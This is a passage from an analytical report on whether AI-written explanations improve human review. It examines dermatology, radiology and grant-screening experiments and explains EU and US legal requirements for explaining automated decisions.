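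Explanations of factual answers are difficult for a different reason: each statement needs its own check. If the foundation's model supports a rejection with five dated claims about the charity's past projects, confirming all five could take longer than reading the application, even though the text looks more checkable than a bare "reject". Readers may take the detail itself as a sign of reliability, much as participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues took agreement between the two assessments as one.

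Zhu and colleagues improved the scores on factual questions by adding information from outside the explanation. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086 for every model and dataset they tried. The method needs a checker that knows more than the model that wrote the explanation, and an organisation already using the best available model would not have one.

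## Do clinicians use explanations better than lay people?

Clinicians can check statements that lay readers have to take on trust, so they should gain more from good explanations and be misled by fewer bad ones. The main evidence comes from two experiments published in 2026. One tested lay people and primary care physicians on skin diseases, and the other tested radiologists on scans.

### Explaining another model's diagnosis

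In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. A short tutorial had taught them the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. The physicians had the much harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease.

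Everyone had help from an image classifier, which was right on exactly 10 of the 12 photographs (83.3%) for each lay participant and on an average of 79.2% for the physicians. One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The others saw the diagnosis with a heatmap, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation. Xu and colleagues had some participants give their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's, and showed others the classifier's first.

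The classifier can't produce text, so GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It received the photograph, the classifier's diagnosis, and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis. It had no access to the classifier's workings, so it could not report how the classifier reached the diagnosis. At best, it could name skin features that fit the diagnosis.

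The instruction also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which left it little room to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the explanations sound more confident. The experiment therefore tested one-sided post-hoc rationales, and explanations that also listed signs against the diagnosis might have had a different effect.

### Lay people followed the classifier more

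The lay people who first answered alone were right 69.7% of the time before they saw the classifier's diagnosis and 75.8% after. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
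| Diagnosis and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, any drop in accuracy on wrong diagnoses equals the rise in people accepting them. Adding the explanation to the diagnosis therefore raised acceptance by a further 4.8 points when the diagnosis was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. This is close to what would happen if explanations only made diagnoses more persuasive, whether right or wrong.

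The two differences add up to 11.3 points, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but neither is significant on its own (*p* = 0.183 and 0.108). This is decent evidence that the text made people follow the classifier more, but the size of the harm when the classifier was wrong is uncertain. If Xu and colleagues divided people evenly, about 78 in each group answered first, and each of them saw only two wrong diagnoses.

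One photograph shows how an explanation for a wrong diagnosis could convince someone who checked it. The classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was true, so a participant who compared the text with the photograph, using the warning signs from the tutorial, would have confirmed the statement and accepted the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely cited signs that were absent but often cited ones that were faint or only partly present.

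Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the classifier was right but the dermatologists rated the explanation poor, lay people still gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps, and about 9 more than from similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's statistics don't establish that, because the difference between good and poor written explanations could be due to chance.

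When the classifier was wrong, written explanations also left lay people's confidence significantly less well matched to their accuracy than the other kinds of help did.

Nearly all of the overall gain came from ordinary moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points with the classifier's help. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The classifier therefore mostly prevented false alarms and did not clearly help people notice cancers. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, a far higher proportion than people would find by photographing their own moles.

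### When does the explanation do net harm?

The explanation had the best overall result in the table, even though it did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. This is because the classifier was right on five photographs out of six. For the explanation, the net gain is

0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = 7.7 points,

and for the diagnosis alone it is

0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 = 4.7 points,

which matches the published 4.8 apart from rounding. The 2.9-point advantage of the explanation isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.102).

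With a less accurate classifier, the losses would count for more. If *p* is the classifier's accuracy and people behave as they did in the experiment, the two kinds of help are equally good when

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) = 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. Below that accuracy, people would do worse with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone. If the text had raised acceptance of right and wrong diagnoses equally, as in the general formula for persuasion, the break-even point would have been 50%.

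By the same arithmetic, showing these people the diagnosis alone improves on their own judgement only if the classifier is right more than about 63% of the time, and showing them the diagnosis with an explanation does so only above about 61%. A classifier that was right 58% of the time would therefore not be worth showing to them. So for any classifier accurate enough to help, adding the explanation would also raise average accuracy.

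That conclusion assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. At the accuracy in the experiment, the explanation led people to accept about 4 more right diagnoses and 1.1 more wrong ones per 100 photographs. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanation does net harm. A person who trusts a wrong "nevus" may leave a melanoma untreated, whereas a person who trusts a wrong "melanoma" will probably see a doctor and find out it was wrong. How much worse it is to accept a wrong diagnosis therefore depends on which of these mistakes the classifier makes more often.

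The calculation also assumes that a worse classifier wouldn't make people more suspicious.

### Primary care physicians

Working alone, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. With the classifier's help this rose to about 33%. The gains differed by kind of help:

| What physicians saw | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 |
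| Diagnosis and heatmap | 21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar photographs | 21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | 17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 |

The clinicians performed best on average without any explanation, as Zewe reports, but the 8.1-point gap between the diagnosis alone and the explanation isn't statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the diagnosis alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation (*p* = 0.205 in the supplement, but 0.268 in the main text). The experiment doesn't show that explanations harmed physicians' accuracy, and it gives no sign that they improved it.

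When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any kind of help. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted its mistakes, and call their expertise a "cognitive firewall". But physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could lose little accuracy, whereas lay people had about 70 points to lose. If a physician would have been wrong alone and switched to the classifier's different wrong diagnosis, she followed bad advice, but her score stayed at zero.

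Xu and colleagues tried to address this by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They called a participant "deferential" if she was never right when the classifier was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (*p* = 0.037). Participants who said they knew more about skin disease were also less likely to be deferential.

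This measure does not distinguish following the classifier from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of getting both of the photographs that the classifier got wrong wrong herself, and she would then count as deferential. Students probably know less about skin disease, so more of them would count as deferential even if they followed the classifier no more often than physicians did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the classifier's answers.

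The physicians' larger problem was that they followed the classifier too little. If they had always copied its diagnosis, they would have been right on about 79% of the photographs. Xu and colleagues counted all three diagnoses that a physician listed, and still only about 60% of the lists included the right one. So on roughly one photograph in five, adding the classifier's diagnosis would have put the right answer on a list that lacked it.

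Explanations seem to have helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without the classifier's help, a significant difference (*p* = 0.018). When the classifier was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of help.

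Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) interprets this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious. That may overstate the result. A correlation of 0.494 with the published *p*-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, so it probably compares physicians with one another rather than individual diagnoses. If so, it shows that the more confident physicians were also more accurate, but not that any one physician knew which of her own diagnoses to doubt.

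### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (April 2026). They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text, as in the physicians' task.

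Twenty-four of the radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, which had read both the description and the scans. Unlike GPT-4V in the skin-disease experiment, it was explaining its own diagnoses. It gave its advice in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | Radiologists | Average length (words) | GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Gain over no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
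| Brief answer | 24 | 63 | 75 | 5.0 |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 30 | 209 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 | 80 | 12.2 |

The 65% counts only the first diagnosis on each list. The right one was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a significant gain over working without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It was 7.2 points better than the brief answer (*p* = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than the list (*p* = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step explanation helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the advice.

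Their figures on how often radiologists followed wrong advice don't support this, at least in comparison with the brief answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong and came with a step-by-step explanation, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. With the brief answer, they did so in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the reasons in it were correct. With the list, they gave its wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some may have been easier to spot.

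Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses gives a false impression of completeness, so physicians stop looking for others. That seems plausible and explains why the list did badly, but not why the step-by-step explanation did well.

The brief answer also gave reasons for the diagnosis. In the one example the paper prints in full, a patient with cancer that had started in the eye, the brief answer is three sentences long and cites the mass in the eye and the tumours in the liver. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a long one, and it can't show how radiologists would have done with no explanation. The step-by-step text in that example names the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the reasons, so it may have worked more like a long post-hoc rationale than a chain of thought, as the paper calls it.

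### Better explanations or better advice?

The instruction to explain step by step also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 16 of 20 cases with the step-by-step format, 15 with the brief format and 13 with the list of diagnoses, counting only the first one listed. Radiologists may therefore have done better with step-by-step explanations because the diagnoses were more often right.

Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time. If they would have got between none and half of the cases right with wrong advice, one more correct diagnosis in 20 would raise their accuracy by roughly 2 to 4.5 points, which is between a quarter and three fifths of the 7.2-point advantage over the brief answer. The three additional correct diagnoses compared with the list would raise it by 6 to 13.5 points, which could account for the whole 9.7-point advantage over the list. But the list often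 included the correct diagnosis further down, so this second estimate is probably too high.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for the problem in two ways, and the results differed. The step-by-step format remained significantly better than both the brief answer (*p* = 0.016) and the list (*p* < 0.001) in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. They separately analyzed the cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Based on the published percentages and group sizes, there seem to have been only eight such cases.

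| | Accuracy on those cases (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6 |
| Brief answer | 89.6 |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 95.8 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 94.0 |

In this comparison, the cleanest in the paper, the list did slightly better than the step-by-step explanation, and the paper reports no significant effect of the step-by-step format. The cases were evidently easy, since radiologists without AI got over three quarters of them right. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit on hard cases.

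The step-by-step explanation's advantage over the brief answer also became less certain when the researchers adjusted for radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics. The paper reports an adjusted advantage of 7.0 points over the brief answer, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.081), and only 3.9 points over the list (*p* = 0.325). These figures may be mislabelled, because the paper also gives the same 7.0 points and *p*-value for a comparison with the group that had no AI. They look like the gains of the brief answer and the list over no AI, which were 5.0 and 2.5 points before the adjustment. In that case, the step-by-step explanation's advantage would be about 8 points over the brief answer and 11 over the list.

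Another adjustment, for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, reduced the advantage of the step-by-step explanation over the brief answer to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict. A step-by-step explanation is necessarily longer than a brief answer and takes longer to read, so adjusting for length and time can remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

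There is good evidence that radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step advice than without AI, but the explanation itself may have contributed much less than 12.2 points. Each format had at most 30 radiologists, so a few unusually skilled ones in one group could also have affected the results. As in the skin-disease experiment, the model alone was more accurate than any of the groups it advised.

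### What difference does expertise make?

The dermatology experiment on its own can't show that expertise protects people from persuasive explanations, because lay people and physicians had different tasks. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. In a questionnaire, participants rated, for example, whether the explanations had helped with their final decision, but they weren't asked whether they had checked the explanations against what they knew.

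*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The table shows how much explanations added for each kind of reader. The baseline is GPT-4's brief answer for the radiologists and the AI's diagnosis alone for everyone else.

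| Readers | Change in accuracy (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | +2.9 | 0.102 |
| Primary care physicians | −8.1 | 0.205 |
| Dermatologists | +2.8 | 0.013 |
| Radiologists | +7.2 | 0.040 |

Clinicians don't clearly benefit more from explanations than lay people. The two kinds of specialist benefited, while the primary care physicians, if anything, did worse with them, possibly because they weren't experts on these photographs. An explanation might list the signs of a rare skin lymphoma, but a physician who seldom sees that disease can't tell whether the signs point to it. Radiologists read scans every day and could judge whether the findings supported the diagnosis.

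This explanation fits the pattern, but the pattern could have other causes. The primary care physicians' result may be due to chance, and much of the radiologists' result may be due to better advice. The model explanations also differed, since GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnoses in a few bullet points, while GPT-4 explained its own at length.

Additional expertise made little visible difference to how much the radiologists gained from AI. Compared with having no AI, specialists reading cases from their own subspecialty gained 13.0 points from step-by-step explanations, 7.9 from brief answers and 3.7 from lists. All radiologists across all cases gained 12.2, 5.0 and 2.5. Additional knowledge may not change how much readers gain from an explanation once they know enough to follow it.

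If that is right, a job title is a poor guide to who will benefit. The foundation's programme officer may be an expert on literacy projects, and would notice an unrealistic claim about tutoring. But she may be no better at judging an explanation of why a sports hall's roof estimate is too low than the lay people were with photographs of moles.

### Seeing the model's answer first

In the skin-disease experiment, participants diagnosed each photograph twice. Some gave their first diagnosis alone and their second after seeing the classifier's answer. Others saw the classifier's answer before their first diagnosis, then reconsidered with it hidden.

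The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first scored 0.5 points higher (95% interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who answered first scored 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0). The interval for physicians is wide enough to include a useful effect in either direction.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the preprint that seeing the classifier's answer first led to worse outcomes when the classifier was wrong. Their main evidence is that the share of deferential participants was higher among those who saw the answer first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. The weakness of this measure described above affects both orders equally, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

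However, none of these differences was significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The physicians' 19-point difference fell to 12.1 points, with an interval from 4.4 points in the opposite direction to 28.6 (*p* = 0.150). When physicians saw the diagnosis alone, the order made practically no difference. This experiment doesn't establish that an explanation anchors physicians more strongly if they read it first, but the idea is worth testing.

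The journal version is more careful than Columbia DBMI's article, which describes clinicians who saw the model's diagnosis first as "noticeably more likely to defer". In the journal abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, the researchers write only that seeing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

Earlier research on diagnostic software points the other way. Spitzer and colleagues cite work in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if the physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because people who are more open to suggestions will accept more right ones as well as more wrong ones. The better order would then depend on how accurate the model is and how much harm its mistakes do, as it does for explanations.

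## Do written rationales improve review in organisations and under the law?

A later test can usually confirm a doctor's diagnosis, but it can't settle some of the judgements organisations ask people to make, such as whether a proposal deserves a closer look. The most relevant experiment took place at MIT Solve, which funds and supports social enterprises and resembles the foundation that rejected the literacy charity. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real proposals there, partly with help from GPT-4.

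### Screening health proposals

MIT Solve had received 531 entries for a challenge on health equity, and the researchers drew the 48 at random. Screeners decided whether each proposal should go on to the next stage. They worked down five criteria and failed a proposal at the first one it didn't meet:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The solution has reached at least the prototype stage.
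3. It addresses the challenge question.
4. It relies on technology.
5. It is good enough to justify an external reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners considered the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts (staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve), 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or with the recommendations and a rationale for each. They had a timer set to two and a half minutes for each proposal.

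GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, using examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. It reasoned step by step, wrote a rationale of about 200 words, and then gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 could give a proposal a 70% probability of meeting a criterion and still recommend failing it. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

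Screeners passed 68% of proposals when they worked alone, 62% when they saw GPT-4's recommendations and 57% when they also saw the rationales. Averaged over the two AI conditions, they failed proposals 9 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, which those working alone couldn't see. Some figures come from the paper's estimated effects.

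| GPT-4's recommendation | Alone (%) | With recommendation (%) | With recommendation and rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24 | 44 | 56 |

Rationales raised screeners' adherence to GPT-4's verdicts by about 12 points when it failed a proposal on a subjective criterion (*p* = 0.006). They made no significant difference when it failed a proposal on an objective criterion or when it passed one. A screener can check whether an application includes a prototype, but has no comparable way to check a verdict on quality.

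Most of GPT-4's influence came from its recommendations, without the rationales. Across all decisions, people's choices matched GPT-4's in 54% of cases when they worked alone, 73% when they saw its recommendations and 75% when they also saw its rationales.

The comparison between subjective and objective criteria also uses different proposals for each. Going by the published rates, GPT-4 failed about 11 proposals on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. With so few proposals, the contrast may be due to one group having better-written rationales or more borderline cases.

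The effects were similar for experts and other screeners, although an experiment with 72 experts could miss a moderate difference. Domain knowledge may not help much when there is no time to use it. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, five 200-word rationales would take over four minutes to read, so nobody could have read them all within the limit. Screeners spent about the same time per proposal in every condition, which suggests that any time spent on the rationales reduced the time spent on the proposal itself.

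### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for everyone except MIT Solve's 20 staff members. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the model. Relative to the pattern among people working alone, the odds of passing the proposal rose by 33% for each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of clicks, or about 2.7 times as many clicks. The researchers take this as early evidence that deeper engagement leads to more scrutiny.

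The evidence is thin. The researchers didn't assign people to click more, and they acknowledge that a screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have searched the proposal for reasons to pass it. The count covered clicks across the whole interface, so it can't be used to tell who read the rationale. The pattern was similar for recommendations without rationales on objective criteria, but the increase of about 19% wasn't statistically significant. The analysis also counted every departure from GPT-4's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

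On subjective criteria, by contrast, screeners who saw only the recommendation and clicked more were more likely to fail the proposal, as GPT-4 had advised. The researchers suggest that these screeners had to find out for themselves why GPT-4 objected, while those given a rationale did not. That would fit with screeners following GPT-4's advice more often when they saw rationales, but click counts don't show whether someone was investigating an objection or looking for an excuse to agree.

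### Did rationales lead to better choices?

To judge the quality of the decisions, the researchers had experts evaluate all 48 proposals in depth. Successive versions of the work describe the results somewhat differently. In the first, screeners with bare recommendations chose better proposals than those who also saw rationales or those who worked alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both AI groups did better than people working alone, and that rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality over bare recommendations. In the newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions.

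In all three versions, adding rationales to bare recommendations did not improve the quality of decisions. The versions differ on whether people who saw rationales still did better than people with no AI, which may be because quality was measured differently. That second result is probably too inconsistent to rely on.

Wright also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, proposals that screeners rejected but the experts would have advanced. Her article describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

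Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only GPT-4's recommendation overrode it 80% of the time when it wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal. Screeners who also saw a rationale did so 40% of the time. If these figures are accurate, the rationales halved the share of these mistakes that screeners caught.

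The 40-point drop in overrides among the good proposals probably describes very few proposals. Across all 28 that GPT-4 recommended failing, overrides fell only from about 41% to 35%. If the rationales had no effect on the other rejected proposals, there were only about four good ones. There could be more if rationales made people override GPT-4 more often on the weak proposals, but the researchers don't report such a benefit. Around 20 people judged each proposal in each condition, so the drop may well be real for those four, but it is much less certain that it would be as large for four others.

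The rationales also seem to have prevented some mistakes. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 article from a technology consultancy, reports that they reduced false positives, the weak proposals that screeners let through. A general push towards rejection would produce both changes. MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries, and its screeners passed 68% on their own, so it wanted some extra strictness. But a good proposal rejected at this stage gets no second reading, while a reviewer at the next stage can still reject a weak one after spending some time on it.

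### Four experts as the truth

Okoone reports that the benchmark came from four experts. Expert opinion is a fairly good standard for the fifth criterion, whether a proposal is worth an external reviewer's time, because a thorough evaluation by several experts comes close to answering that question. It is also reasonable to treat the experts' judgments as more reliable than the screeners', since the screeners had only two and a half minutes and the experts took longer.

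Still, four people are a small sample of expert opinion. Suppose the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of 0.4. The average rating of one panel of four would then have a correlation of

4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73

with the average rating of another. If each panel advanced the better half of the proposals, the two would disagree about roughly a quarter of them, or 12 of the 48. The handful of good proposals that GPT-4 wrongly rejected might then include several that a second panel would have rejected too.

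Random disagreement of this kind doesn't favour one condition over another, because the same panel judged every proposal and the researchers assigned conditions at random. It would mostly make real differences harder to detect. A systematic difference in standards is more serious, because if the panel was more generous than MIT Solve wanted its screeners to be, anything that made screeners stricter would appear to increase false negatives.

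The panel may also have judged the proposals on a different basis from the screeners. Ayoubi says the experts rated the proposals' quality, but three of the five criteria concern eligibility. A screener who fails an excellent idea because it has no prototype has followed the rules, yet the comparison could count her decision as a mistake. The cleanest test would use only proposals that meet the objective criteria and report how much the experts agreed with one another.

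The 2025 version warns that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. Expert ratings are weak evidence for this because experts can also undervalue such ideas, and because nobody yet knows which of the 48 proposals will succeed.

MIT Solve has adopted the tool, and its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved screening time in 2025 while maintaining the quality of evaluation. It adds that AI helped novice reviewers most, and it repeats the warning about persuasive rationales. It also reports that screening the more than 2,900 applications would otherwise have taken over 190 hours, which implies about four minutes per application without the tool and two with it. A reviewer can't do much to check a 200-word argument about quality in two minutes.

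### European data protection law

MIT Solve chose to show its screeners rationales, but some organisations are legally required to explain their decisions. The literacy charity couldn't rely on most of these requirements, because the European rules below protect individuals and the American ones concern credit. A person applying for a loan or a job has more protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give their own view and demand human intervention. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

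The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result, but not to give her a complex formula, since she couldn't be expected to understand it.

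A plausible but unfaithful rationale would not satisfy this standard. If the credit check had depended on her address and the company gave her a convincing paragraph about her income, she would have learned nothing about the principles actually applied. An outsider could also test the Court's suggestion about different data by changing the data and running the model again. Experiments on whether explanations let readers predict a model's other answers test much the same thing.

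But she would struggle to detect an unfaithful rationale. The judgment does not prescribe a test that a company must run on its explanations. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official could use that material to check the explanation, but most people who receive an explanation that looks sensible will have no reason to complain.

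The GDPR's requirements for human review are less precise. Because Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, an organisation can try to avoid it by having a person approve each answer. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that this person's involvement must be meaningful and that she must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice also read Article 22 broadly in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

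Neither the guidelines nor the judgment requires an organisation to measure how many wrong answers its reviewers reject. A high acceptance rate might mean that review is a formality or that the model is good. In the MIT Solve results, rationales made people follow GPT-4 more often on subjective criteria, so a rationale meant to support human judgement could make a decision more automated in practice.

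### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort job applicants, decide on public benefits or assess an individual's creditworthiness. The Act does not list systems used to award a private foundation's grants to charities as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

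Article 14 doesn't require a written rationale, but a developer might offer one to help reviewers interpret the output. A developer who knew that its system's rationales often left out the deciding factor would find it hard to argue that they served this purpose, because an unfaithful rationale would be a poor basis for a correct interpretation. However, the article doesn't set a standard of faithfulness, and a reviewer can also oversee a system by checking the case itself.

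The word "effectively" is the best argument for requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, but the detailed provisions concern what reviewers are able to do. MIT Solve's screeners would have met several of these conditions, since they knew that the recommendations came from an AI, had been trained in the task and could override any recommendation. The rationales still made them more likely to accept GPT-4's subjective objections. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system, but not from the reviewer's final decisions.

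The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must generally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Even this rule doesn't specify how many false matches they should catch.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of most listed high-risk systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated.

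Human involvement makes it harder to say what a faithful explanation would be. Suppose a bank's model marks down a loan application for its informal tone, but the rationale it generates is that the applicant's debts are too high. A loan officer checks the debts, agrees and refuses the loan. If she tells the applicant that his debts were the reason, she describes her own decision truthfully, even though the model's rationale was unfaithful. But an applicant with the same debts and a more formal application might have received a favourable recommendation and a loan.

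Article 86 covers both the system's role and the elements of the decision, so an explanation that mentioned only the debts would arguably be incomplete. But the officer has no way to know about the tone unless someone tests the model on pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. The article doesn't explicitly require such tests, nor does it require evidence that officers catch the model's mistakes.

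Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Organisations can check the current version of the Act for the date that applies to them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

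American credit law has the plainest requirement that reasons be true. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the factors that mattered even if an applicant wouldn't see their relevance. A rationale therefore has to be faithful to pass the test, but it doesn't have to be plausible. If religion determined the outcome of a real application, as it may have in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a notice citing the applicant's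 debts would be false, and the refusal would also be illegal discrimination.

Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or what length would have been enough. An applicant may therefore receive a true reason that doesn't help her predict the result of her next application. The information the European Court suggested, on how different data would have changed the result, would be more useful to her.

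In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, warned that the post-hoc methods some lenders use to explain complex models' decisions only approximate those models. Lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The circular did not specifically address language models' rationales, but its reasoning applies to them. A lender that copied a model's paragraph into a refusal notice would need evidence that the factors in that paragraph had affected the decision.

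None of this requires a person to review the decision, so there is no duty to show that reviewers catch errors. If a loan officer makes the decision herself, the commentary requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors she actually reviewed. This raises the same difficulty as Article 86, because her reasons can be true even if the recommendation that influenced her was based on other factors.

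A duty to give applicants reasons also doesn't ensure that the lender's staff want to know them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. This suggests that participants preferred not to learn that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory.

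## Which changes make human review more accurate?

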